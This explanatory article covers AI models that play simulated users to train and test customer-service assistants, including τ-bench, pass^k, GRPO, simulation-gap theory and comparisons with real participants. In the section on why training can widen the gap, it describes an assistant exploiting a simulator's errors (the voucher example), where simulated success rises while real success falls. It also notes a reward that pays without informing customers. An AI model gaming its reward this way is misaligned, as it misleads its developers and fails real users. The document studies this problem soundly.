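# Simulated humans as trainers and evaluators of AI systems

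## How one AI plays the human for another

A simulated user is an AI model that plays the human side of a conversation to train or test another AI system. It may play a customer, patient, student or professional. Researchers working on telephone dialogue systems tried the idea in the 1990s with small statistical models. Since about 2023, general-purpose chat models have taken over this role, and a developer can now create a new simulated customer by writing a paragraph of instructions.

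Systems trained or evaluated with simulated users go on to talk to people, so the value of simulation depends on whether a system that does well with simulated users also does well with real ones. Fidelity is how closely simulated users match real ones in wording, behaviour, decisions or ratings. The simulation gap is the difference between a result with simulated users and the corresponding result with real users.

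### The parts of the loop

The system being trained or tested plays the assistant. The simulated user writes the human's turns, and another model, the judge, scores the conversation. When software can check for success directly, such as by looking for a changed record in a database, a simple rule can replace the judge.

A simulated human can supply the human's turns or score the result, for instance by rating how satisfied the "student" was with a lesson. Developers sometimes use one model for both jobs, which carry different risks. A simulated customer's stilted English may do little harm if a database check decides the score, but if the same model also does the scoring, its preferences directly affect the result.

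Most simulated users are prompted simulators, which are general-purpose chat models instructed to act as a user. (A fine-tuned simulator has had further training on what real people wrote, so that it predicts a user's next message.) Because chat models are trained to answer users, the software running a prompted simulator swaps the labels in the conversation. It presents the assistant's messages as if a user had written them and treats the chat model's reply as the simulated user's next message. The setup in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) also removes the assistant's original instructions, private reasoning and raw tool output, since a real user wouldn't see them.

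From the assistant's side, the customer is part of the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups simulated users with models that predict the next web page or the output of a computer terminal. Each takes the current state and an action and returns the text that follows. The comparison is useful, although people are harder to predict than terminals.

### One task from start to finish

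Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a widely used version of this loop, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service assistants. The benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, covers an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. The assistant gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. The simulated user gets an instruction that the assistant never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

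In a simpler task, invented for illustration, the hidden instruction describes Dana Whitlock, postcode 60614, who wants to return the kettle from her last order and keep the lamp. She would like the refund on PayPal but will accept her credit card if the shop insists, and she does not remember the order number. The shop's policy requires the assistant to identify customers first, to refund only to the original payment method or a gift card the customer already has, and to get a clear yes before changing any record.

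The simulated user, playing Dana, first writes only that it would like to return a kettle, because its general instructions tell it to give out information only as the conversation needs it. The assistant asks for an email address or a name and postcode, and the simulated user gives Dana's name and postcode. The assistant then makes a tool call, which is a structured request to the shop's software, and gets her customer number. Two more calls retrieve her orders and the contents of the latest one, a kettle and a lamp, both charged to her credit card. The simulated user sees only the assistant's next message, not the tool calls or their results. That message names the kettle, the price and the card, and asks whether to go ahead.

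She asks for PayPal instead. The assistant explains that policy doesn't allow this, and she agrees to the card. The assistant then makes the only call that changes anything, a return request with the order number, the kettle's item number and the card's identifier. It tells her the return is under way. The simulated user has nothing left to ask for, so it writes a fixed stop marker instead of a message, and the program ends the conversation.

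A program, not a model, grades the result. It compares the final database with the one the task's author specified beforehand, in which the kettle has a return request, the refund goes to the card and the lamp is untouched. The score is 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ, as they would if the assistant gave in and sent the refund to PayPal or also took back the lamp. In some tasks, the assistant must also have told the customer a particular fact, such as the size of the refund, to score 1.

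The method is inexpensive and its results are hard to dispute, but it only works if each set of instructions leads to one correct ending, which is why Dana's instructions include a fallback for the refund. It would also pass an assistant that was rude to Dana, or never waited for her to say yes, as long as the right return went through.

### Counting only the tasks that succeed every time

A company's assistant meets the same request thousands of times, so Yao and colleagues wanted a measure of reliability as well as average success. Their pass^k is the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the assistant makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds in *c* of them, the estimate for that task is

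C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick *b* things from *a*. Suppose Dana's task runs eight times and the assistant gets it right six times. Then pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. For two attempts it is 15/28, about 54%, and for four it is 15/70, about 21%. For all eight it is zero. Programming benchmarks often report the more forgiving pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any one of the attempts works, and which therefore rises with *k*.

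The measure distinguishes between assistants with the same average score. An assistant that always solves half the tasks and always fails the others has a pass^1 and a pass^8 of 50%. If it instead had a 50% chance of solving each task on every try, its pass^1 would still be 50%, but its pass^8 would be about 0.4%. When the benchmark came out in 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved fewer than half the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% in the shop. Newer models have since surpassed those scores.

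Both models choose their words partly at random, so some of the unreliability across repeated attempts comes from the simulated customer. The customer also causes some of the failures, so the AI being tested may lose a point for a mistake it didn't make. In *τ²-Bench*, the successor to the original benchmark, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) reported a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in the shop tasks, including 12% with critical errors.

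Barres and colleagues tried to reduce the simulated user's errors by giving it less room to invent. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, it has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on or off. When the assistant asks what the status bar shows, the simulated user looks it up. The simulated user's error rate in these tasks was 16%, and its critical error rate was 6%. The researchers also tested the assistant without a user, letting it operate the phone itself. Its scores were around 20 points lower when it had to guide a customer, so a good part of the difficulty came from communicating with the user.

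### Turning the test into training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, each attempt is a whole conversation. A complete simulated conversation is called a rollout, and its score is the reward.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used τ-bench this way. GPT-4o played every customer across 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The assistant attempted each task eight times per pass through the set, with a limit of 30 turns, and earned 1 for the right outcome and 0 otherwise. The researchers dropped the requirement to tell the customer particular facts because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. A trained assistant could therefore earn full reward without giving customers the information they had asked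 for.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, handles this by training a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how well the first should do. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the second model. It runs the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

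advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the assistant attempts Dana's task in four rollouts. It handles everything correctly in the first, agrees to PayPal in the second, returns the lamp too in the third, and insists on an order number she does not have in the fourth. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the assistant's words and tool calls in the first conversation more likely and those in the other three less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from a large change in probability, and a penalty applies as the model drifts from a reference copy.

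If three of the four had succeeded, each success would have received an advantage of only +0.58 and the lone failure −1.73, so a rare outcome changes the model more than a common one. If all four had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about the task from the group. This is one reason to train a model on example conversations first, as Zhao and colleagues did with about 2,000. It is also a reason to sample many attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than its predecessors, because each attempt's advantage is measured only relative to the others. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.

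Only the assistant learns. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a recent version of the loop in which the simulated user is frozen. The user's messages stay in the conversation history, but the calculation that updates the assistant leaves them out. Otherwise, training would also push the assistant towards writing the user's messages.

The basic method gives every word the assistant wrote in a rollout the same advantage, so it penalizes the good identification at the start of the conversation that later went wrong over PayPal. The advantage also depends partly on luck. If Dana happens not to mention PayPal in one rollout, the assistant has an easier conversation and is rewarded as if it had been more skilled.

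*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) addresses this bluntness by adding rewards for individual turns. On the airline tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 58.0% to 69.5%, and one with 4 billion improved from 63.8% to 66.7%. Because the customers in the test were also simulated, these figures don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to people.

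### Why developers simulate people

The oldest argument for a simulated user is that recorded calls show a developer what customers said to the old system, but not what they would say to a new one that opens differently. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reported that one group was working with around 10^87 possible dialogue states, while the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues. A simulated user can respond to whatever the learning system tries, including strategies that appear in none of the recordings.

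Recruited people could do that too, but slowly. The table bases its estimate on the training run by Zhao and colleagues, which comes to 33,000 conversations (165 tasks, 25 passes and 8 rollouts per task). Updates happen after every 32 tasks, or 256 conversations, so there are about 129 rounds. The table assumes that 20 recruited people each work eight hours a day at $15 an hour and take five minutes per conversation. It also assumes that all 256 simulated conversations in a round run at once and that the slowest takes four minutes. The price of a simulated customer, $0.23 per conversation, comes from Yao and colleagues in 2024. Both sides of the comparison exclude computing for the assistant and time for the updates.

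| | Recruited people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once | 20 | 256 |
| Time for 33,000 conversations | about 17 working days | about 9 hours |
| Cost of the human side | about $41,000 | about $7,600 |

These assumptions are rough, and any of them could easily be halved or doubled. Still, the bigger saving is time, and it matters more each time an experiment is repeated. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* compares two training methods on two models with three random seeds each, for a total of twelve runs, and few research groups could recruit people for that many conversations.

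Tests with simulated customers are also easier to repeat. The database returns to its starting state after each conversation, and two versions of an assistant can face the same customers with the same hidden wishes. *T1-Bench* (2026), which uses the loop for searching, booking and cancelling across several service domains, relies on fixed data and working tools for this reason. The repetition is imperfect because a simulated customer may phrase things differently the second time, but a recruited person would already know the problem.

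Simulated humans also make training safer, because an assistant learning by trial and error can make mistakes without harming anyone. A half-trained assistant might otherwise cancel the wrong flight for a real passenger or tell a real patient who needs treatment to stay at home.

### Before language models

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulated users for spoken dialogue systems in 1997. These users produced intentions, such as "give the destination", and chose each one based only on the system's last action, so they could contradict themselves. Schatzmann and colleagues give the example of a caller who is flying from New York and, one question later, to New York. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini described dialogue as a series of decisions with penalties, which made it possible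 to apply reinforcement learning.

The simulated caller lacked a purpose. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave it a goal and an agenda, a stack of things still to say, and let both change during the dialogue. A caller might want the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. If the system offers a wine bar and asks about price, the caller adds "cheap" to the stack and then puts the correction about beer on top, so it gives the correction first. Their system trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues, earning 20 points for success and losing one per turn. Then 40 people tried it in 160 dialogues and completed 90.6% of them, although the speech recogniser had a word error rate of nearly 30%. The trial showed that such training could work with people, but it did not compare the system with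 any other, and the researchers said the result was not necessarily the best possible.

Agenda-based simulators needed hand-written rules for each new subject. Neural networks later learned to simulate users from recorded dialogues, and in 2023 researchers began prompting large language models to do so, as in *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*. Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue*, skipped fine-tuning because they wanted more varied language than earlier simulators produced. Their simulator's language was more varied, and it could hold conversations with several dialogue systems, especially when the simulated user had only one goal.

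## What theory predicts about learning and measuring with imitation people

Reinforcement-learning theory gives some guidance on when an assistant that improves with simulated users will also improve with people. Basic statistics shows why ten thousand simulated conversations can estimate an assistant's success rate less accurately than a few dozen human ones, and how a small human sample can correct the simulated estimate.

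### The user as part of the environment

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the transition function of the assistant's environment. In reinforcement learning, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is its reply, so the next state depends on whether the user agrees, objects, misreads the question, leaves or does something else.

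Suppose each conversation ends with a score between 0 and 1, and let π, the usual symbol for a way of choosing actions, stand for the assistant. Training looks for the π with the highest

J_sim(π) = average score over conversations between π and the simulated user

whereas the developer cares about

J_human(π) = average score over conversations between π and real users

The shop's database, its policy and the scoring rule can be the same with simulated and real customers. If they are, and both groups of customers want the same things, the simulation gap J_sim(π) − J_human(π) comes entirely from differences between their replies.

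### How small errors add up

Total variation distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between matching probabilities. Suppose the assistant has just told Dana that it can't refund her to PayPal. Real customers in her position accept the card 70% of the time, argue 20% of the time and leave 10% of the time. The simulated Dana accepts 75% of the time, argues 20% and leaves 5%. The differences are 5, 0 and 5 points, so the total variation distance is 0.05 and the two sets of probabilities overlap by 95%.

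Let ε be the largest such distance at any point in any conversation. Now imagine the same assistant talking to a real and a simulated customer side by side. Because the probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, it is possible to pair the random draws so that the two customers give the same reply with probability at least 1 − ε. While their replies agree, the two conversations are identical. After *n* replies they are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Identical conversations get the same score, and any other pair of scores differs by at most 1. Therefore

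|J_sim(π) − J_human(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε

With five replies and an ε of 0.05, the simple bound on the right allows a gap of 25 points, and the sharper bound in the middle allows 22.6. With twenty replies, the simple bound reaches 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any gap, while the sharper bound is 64.

The simple version belongs to a family of results known as the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the sharper version for rewards that arrive at every step, and proves that it can't be improved without further assumptions. The proof uses an example that can be adapted to customer service. If real customers never hang up, simulated ones hang up 5% of the time at each of five replies, and the assistant scores 1 when the customer stays to the end, then it succeeds with every real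 customer but only 77.4% of simulated ones, a gap of 22.6 points.

Most simulators will do better than this bound, because their errors partly cancel or don't affect the score. But the bound omits some sources of error. If the simulated user also grades the conversation, and its grade can be off by 0.1 even when the conversation is identical, the bound rises from 22.6 to 30.4 points.

Another problem is that ε, taken literally, is close to 1 for almost any simulator, because two people who mean the same thing rarely type the same sentence. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static is a poor copy of the room, but it gives the right value for every policy. Phrasing can likewise be ignored if neither the assistant nor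 the judge reacts to it, but they often do. For example, an assistant may handle "refund to card ok" well but mishandle a long, confused message with the same meaning.

Dann and colleagues compare four standards for a simulator. From strictest to loosest, it must match whole trajectories, match each step, give the right average score for every policy of interest, or give the right score only for the best policy. They reject the loosest because two environments can have the same best score but reward quite different behaviour. The third standard is the natural target for training an assistant, because it allows a simulated customer to use odd English but not to accept offers that real customers refuse.

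### Why training can widen the gap

Using the largest ε anywhere is pessimistic, because the assistant may never reach the conversations where the simulator is worst. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that instead averages the distance over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator. This makes the bound more useful for testing a fixed assistant, but the relevant ε then depends on both the simulator and the assistant, and changes when the assistant does.

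In an invented example, simulated customers behave just like real ones except when the assistant offers a voucher instead of a refund. Simulated customers accept the voucher 90% of the time and real ones 30%, and the judge counts acceptance as success. Before training, the assistant offers vouchers in 2% of conversations and otherwise takes its ordinary approach, which succeeds 70% of the time with both groups.

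| | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (vouchers in 2% of conversations) | 70.4% | 69.2% |
| After training (vouchers in every conversation) | 90% | 30% |

A test before training would have shown a gap of 1.2 points, and the simulator would have looked accurate. Training then makes voucher offers more likely because they earn more reward, and the gap grows to 60 points. Dann and colleagues call this simulator exploitation. They point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that the policy learns to visit repeatedly.

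Lobel and Parr limit how much worse the assistant that wins in simulation can be with people than the best available assistant. The limit is twice the largest error in any simulated score, because simulation may underrate the best assistant and overrate the winner. If each score can be off by up to 22.6 points, the winner can be up to about 45 points worse with people, so the guarantee is weak.

Prompted simulators may add to the problem by being too predictable. Suh and colleagues argue that a role-playing model responds in almost the same way each time it faces the same situation, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant trained with such a model may learn to handle only a narrow range of the conversations it will have with people.

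Training the simulator on human conversations reduces some errors, but those conversations took place with a particular assistant. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a form of the lemma in which error comes from two sources, the simulator's error on its training data and the distance between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. A simulator built from last year's chat logs therefore becomes less trustworthy the more the new assistant differs from the one in those logs.

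Repeatedly refitting the simulator to fresh logs doesn't always help either. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells out of everything it stocks. Its records don't show whether a larger order would have sold too. Likewise, if the deployed assistant never offers vouchers, its logs contain no reactions to vouchers, so refitting the simulator to those logs won't correct its error about them. Correcting it requires offering vouchers to a few real customers. Parikh and colleagues favour a small randomised experiment over continual exploration when a bad action is expensive and the old behaviour may still be best.

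Dann and colleagues propose using a two-player game to build a simulator that withstands this pressure. One player searches for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. On simple control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Doing the same for a simulator of customers would be harder because each round needs new conversations with people.

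### What ten thousand conversations buy

More conversations reduce the random error of an average, but they leave its bias unchanged. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 78% of simulated users and 64% of people. These figures are illustrative. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent conversations, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives

| | 10,000 simulated conversations | 200 human conversations |
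|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 78% | 64% |
| Standard error | 0.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Bias | 14 points | 0 |
| Typical 95% interval | 77.2% to 78.8% | 57.3% to 70.7% |

The simulated interval is narrow and doesn't contain the right answer. Another 90,000 simulated conversations would make it narrower still. In this example, twelve human conversations have a standard error of 13.9 points, so for estimating the success rate they are about as good as any number of simulated ones. With a bias of only 2 points, the simulated test would be worth about 576 human conversations. The difficulty is that a developer can't tell a bias of 2 from a bias of 14 without asking some people. (The human test has no bias only if the people in it resemble the assistant's real users.)

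### Correcting the average with a small human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general way to combine a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. The underlying estimator is older and comes from survey sampling. To apply it here, the developer runs *n* tasks twice, once with a person and once with a simulated user, and runs *N* further tasks with simulated users only. Call the human score Y and the simulated score F. The estimate is

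(average of F over the N tasks) + (average of Y − F over the n paired tasks)

In the example, the first average is about 78% and the second about −14 points, so the estimate lands near 64%. It is unbiased however bad the simulator is, provided that both sets of tasks come from the same population. Its variance is

Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N

compared with Var(Y)/n for the human sample alone. When N is very large, the correction therefore helps only if Var(Y − F) is smaller than Var(Y). This is the same as requiring the correlation between human and simulated scores to exceed half the ratio of their standard deviations, SD(F)/(2 SD(Y)). With success rates of 78% and 64%, the correlation has to be above 0.43, or 0.44 once the finite N of 10,000 is taken into account.

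If it is lower, the simulated data make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the simulated part by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the simulated data, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is Cov(Y, F)/((1 + n/N) Var(F)). The next table applies both methods to the running example, with 200 pairs and 10,000 further simulated conversations, assuming that the developer knows the best λ.

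| Paired tasks with the same result | Correlation | Standard error, original | Standard error, weighted | Weighted estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 of 200 | 0.00 | 4.5 points | 3.4 points | 200 human conversations |
| 156 of 200 | 0.51 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points | 267 human conversations |
| 172 of 200 | 0.71 | 2.5 points | 2.4 points | 393 human conversations |

The last row shows the highest agreement possible with these success rates, and even then 10,000 simulated conversations add less than 200 more human ones would. The simulated conversations would cost about $2,300 at the 2024 price of $0.23 each, while recruiting people for 193 more five-minute conversations at $15 an hour would cost about $240. Cheaper models would change this cost comparison, but prediction-powered inference cannot make a small human study as informative as an enormous one.

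The correction also depends on how well simulated results correlate with real ones, and even a faithful simulator can fail to produce that correlation. Suppose a simulator gives every reply with exactly the right probability, and all the tasks are equally difficult. Whether a real person or a simulated user succeeds at a given task is then a matter of chance, so their results are uncorrelated. The original correction would add noise, even though the simulated average was already right. A developer can reduce this problem by running each task many times with simulated users and using the average as F. The correlation then reflects how well the simulated averages distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

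In practice the developer has to estimate the weight λ from the same small human sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method then beats the human sample alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 pairs, which is easy to reach, but 0.24 for 20 pairs. They also found that using the same data for the weight and the estimate can make the reported uncertainty too small, and recommend splitting the sample.

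A similar mistake is to adjust the simulator's prompt until it fits the 200 people and then use the same people to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this makes the errors look smaller than they are and the confidence interval too narrow. The correction also applies only to the assistant in the paired sample. After another round of training, the developer needs new pairs because the difference between human and simulated scores may have changed, as in the voucher example.

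*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tried this kind of correction on two trials that encouraged people to get a COVID-19 vaccine, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Language models predicted whether each participant would be vaccinated. In Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines, the largest gain in precision was equivalent to adding about 250 participants (15%) to the existing 1,657. An ordinary regression on four of those questions came within 3 percentage points of that gain. In Ghana, the models didn't improve precision. Both trials involved single decisions rather than conversations, but the results suggest that the middle row of the table may be optimistic.

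This kind of statistical calibration provides a guarantee that uncorrected simulation lacks, even when the gain is modest. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish it from the more common practice of trusting a simulator in a new study because it matched people in an earlier one. They consider that practice useful for exploring ideas and choosing which experiments to run, but not for confirming a result, because a match in one setting can't rule out systematic error in another.

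### When rankings survive

Developers often need only to know which of two assistants is better. If the simulator adds 14 points to both, the bias cancels. In general,

simulated difference = true difference + (bias for A − bias for B)

so the order survives unless the difference in bias outweighs the true difference in the opposite direction. Suppose assistant A succeeds with 64% of people and assistant B with 60%. A simulator that adds 14 points to each gets the order right, with 78% and 74%. One that adds 14 points to A and 20 to B puts B ahead, with 80%.

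Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, asked six language models to answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries. Their estimates of the share of a country choosing an answer were off by 19.9 percentage points on average, and their estimates of the difference between two countries were off by 16.6 points. If the errors for the two countries had been unrelated, the error in the difference would have been larger than the error for a single country, so a good deal of the error cancelled, though what remained was still large. The study compared countries, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing assistants.

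*AutoSim* (2026) offers a more direct test. It ranked twelve conversational search systems by a simulated user's satisfaction and compared the order with one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation, was 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on about 83% of pairs. Among the six systems closest in quality, it was 0.33 on the 2023 tasks, which could easily be chance, and 0.87 on the 2024 tasks. A simulator may therefore be good enough to reject a clearly worse assistant but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

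Developers most often compare an assistant before and after training, using the same simulator for training and measurement. Equal bias is least likely in this comparison because the untrained assistant has had no opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. In the voucher example, the simulator shows an improvement of about 20 points, although success with people has fallen by 39.

A simulated user may also be biased toward one assistant. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this bias by telling a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. The agents' scores and ranks shifted, but none of four existing sets of tests for simulated users detected the change. Because this bias can differ between assistants, a correction measured on one may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge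 Estimation* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, and it applies equally to simulated users. The safest way to compare assistants is to collect a paired human sample for each one.

### When the treatment changes the user

Bias can also differ between two assistants because the simulated person changes depending on which assistant he is talking to. Lin, Yun and colleagues call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*, a Google DeepMind paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Suppose a developer wants to compare two health coaches and tells a model to play a 30-year-old man. The instruction leaves out nearly everything about the man, so the model fills in the rest from context, including what the coach says. He may become a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone who exercises now and then if the coach speaks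 in general ones.

In a randomised trial, the coach a man is assigned doesn't affect who he was before they met. L stands for the traits in the instruction, X for everything about the person and A for the coach. A real trial averages over the people described by P(X | L), which is the same for both coaches. The simulated experiment averages over P(X | A, L), which may differ between coaches.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 50% of athletes and 80% of casual exercisers are satisfied, whichever coach they get. Neither coach is better. If the technical coach draws out an athlete 70% of the time, the simulated satisfaction rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%. If the general coach does so 20% of the time, the rate is 74%. The developer sees a 15-point advantage for the general coach that comes entirely from a change in who is answering. Lin and colleagues write the relationship as

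true effect = observed effect − selection bias

where the selection bias is the change in the outcome caused only by the change in the simulated person, averaged over the two treatments. Here it is 15 points, and the true effect is zero. In other cases drift could hide a real effect.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to training on text in which people weren't randomly assigned to their conversations. Athletes seek out technical coaches, so technical talk is evidence about the listener unless an experimenter assigned the coach. A simulator could therefore predict recorded conversations perfectly and still give the wrong replies to a new assistant, even with plenty of accurate training data.

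To detect drift, the researchers ask simulated users about things the treatment shouldn't change, such as race or citizenship, and compare the answers under the two treatments using total variation distance. Epidemiologists call such questions negative controls. In one experiment, simulated users read a statement for or against stricter border enforcement before answering a survey question about illegal immigration. In two others, an assistant praised or criticized a book or film over several turns, and the simulated user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most of the experiments used 100 personas with 30 trials each.

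Most of the models tested shifted their answers to the control questions. In the film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models shifted very little, which fits the idea that models drift because they are good at inferring context. If so, a stronger model might be a worse participant in this respect, though a comparison among six models is weak evidence for that.

The proposed remedy is to specify more about the simulated person in advance. The researchers asked the simulated user for more details under both treatments, picked one of the answers at random, added it to the instruction for both and started again. General details such as income and education sometimes made drift worse at first. Details closely related to the topic, such as how many books the person reads in a year, worked better. Drift fell for many models but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the smaller ones, in the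 conversation experiments. The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled.

A settled estimate could still be wrong, because Lin and colleagues didn't run the same experiments with people. Some of the measured shift is also sampling noise, since total variation distance can't fall below zero and small samples push it up. The method can only detect drift in traits someone thought to ask about. The vaccination trials also give reason for caution about estimated effects. After fine-tuning on a pilot sample, the models of Batistoni and colleagues matched most of the Swedish vaccination rates to within sampling error. But they underestimated the effect of a cash payment, putting it at 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points when it was 4.7 among the remaining participants. Across all five Swedish treatments, a forecast of no effect was at least as accurate as the models' forecasts.

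## Comparisons with recruited people on the same tasks

The most direct way to measure the simulation gap is to have people play the user in a test built for simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this for 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each participant read a customer's instructions, chatted with the assistant, typed a stop command when the task seemed to be over and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task once, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 AI models play the customer on the same tasks. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

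Having three groups shows how much people differ from one another, which sets a realistic limit on how closely a simulator could match them. But the researchers kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the customer properly and answered the survey carefully. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that one of the researchers had passed. This screening removes careless work, but it may also remove some of the confusion that makes people harder to serve than simulators.

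### How people write when they play the customer

The differences in wording are large. These are the rates for GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators, and for the participants:

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite wording, such as "please" or "sorry" | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

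In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the question in complete sentences, said straight away that it didn't remember the order number, and needed only three messages. In an airline task, a participant whose assistant had opened the wrong booking repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and moved on to another part of the request.

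Zhou and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the pattern. Their counts come from word lists and text matching over all messages, so a counted change of approach may not be a reaction to a mistake by the assistant.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found similar politeness in a smaller study with a different assistant, GPT-4o. They used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Polite wording appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's. Simulated customers also asked questions roughly twice as often. But their messages averaged 13 words, about the same as people's, so wordiness seems to depend more on the setup than politeness does.

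A simulated user can seem human and still be a poor way to test AI systems. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, four annotators compared 156 pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But in *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) found almost no correlation between a simulated search user passing this kind of test, with a classifier as the judge, and ranking search systems correctly (0.09 across 48 cases).

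### Success rates with people and with simulators

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The figure for people has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point difference, although this is the largest difference among many simulators. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with four simulators that developers had fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the instructions rather than to greater realism.

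They describe the general-purpose simulators as an "easy mode". A simulated customer volunteers the details, stays patient and adapts when the assistant makes a mistake. This explanation is plausible, but part of the gap may come from recruited people following the script less carefully. If a participant misreads the instructions and returns one item instead of two, the conversation fails the database check, even if the assistant did everything the participant asked.

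Seshadri and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The assistant alone caused 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. Real customers also forget things and misunderstand questions, so some of the failures participants caused would happen outside the study too. Others happen only because the participant is working from someone else's instructions.

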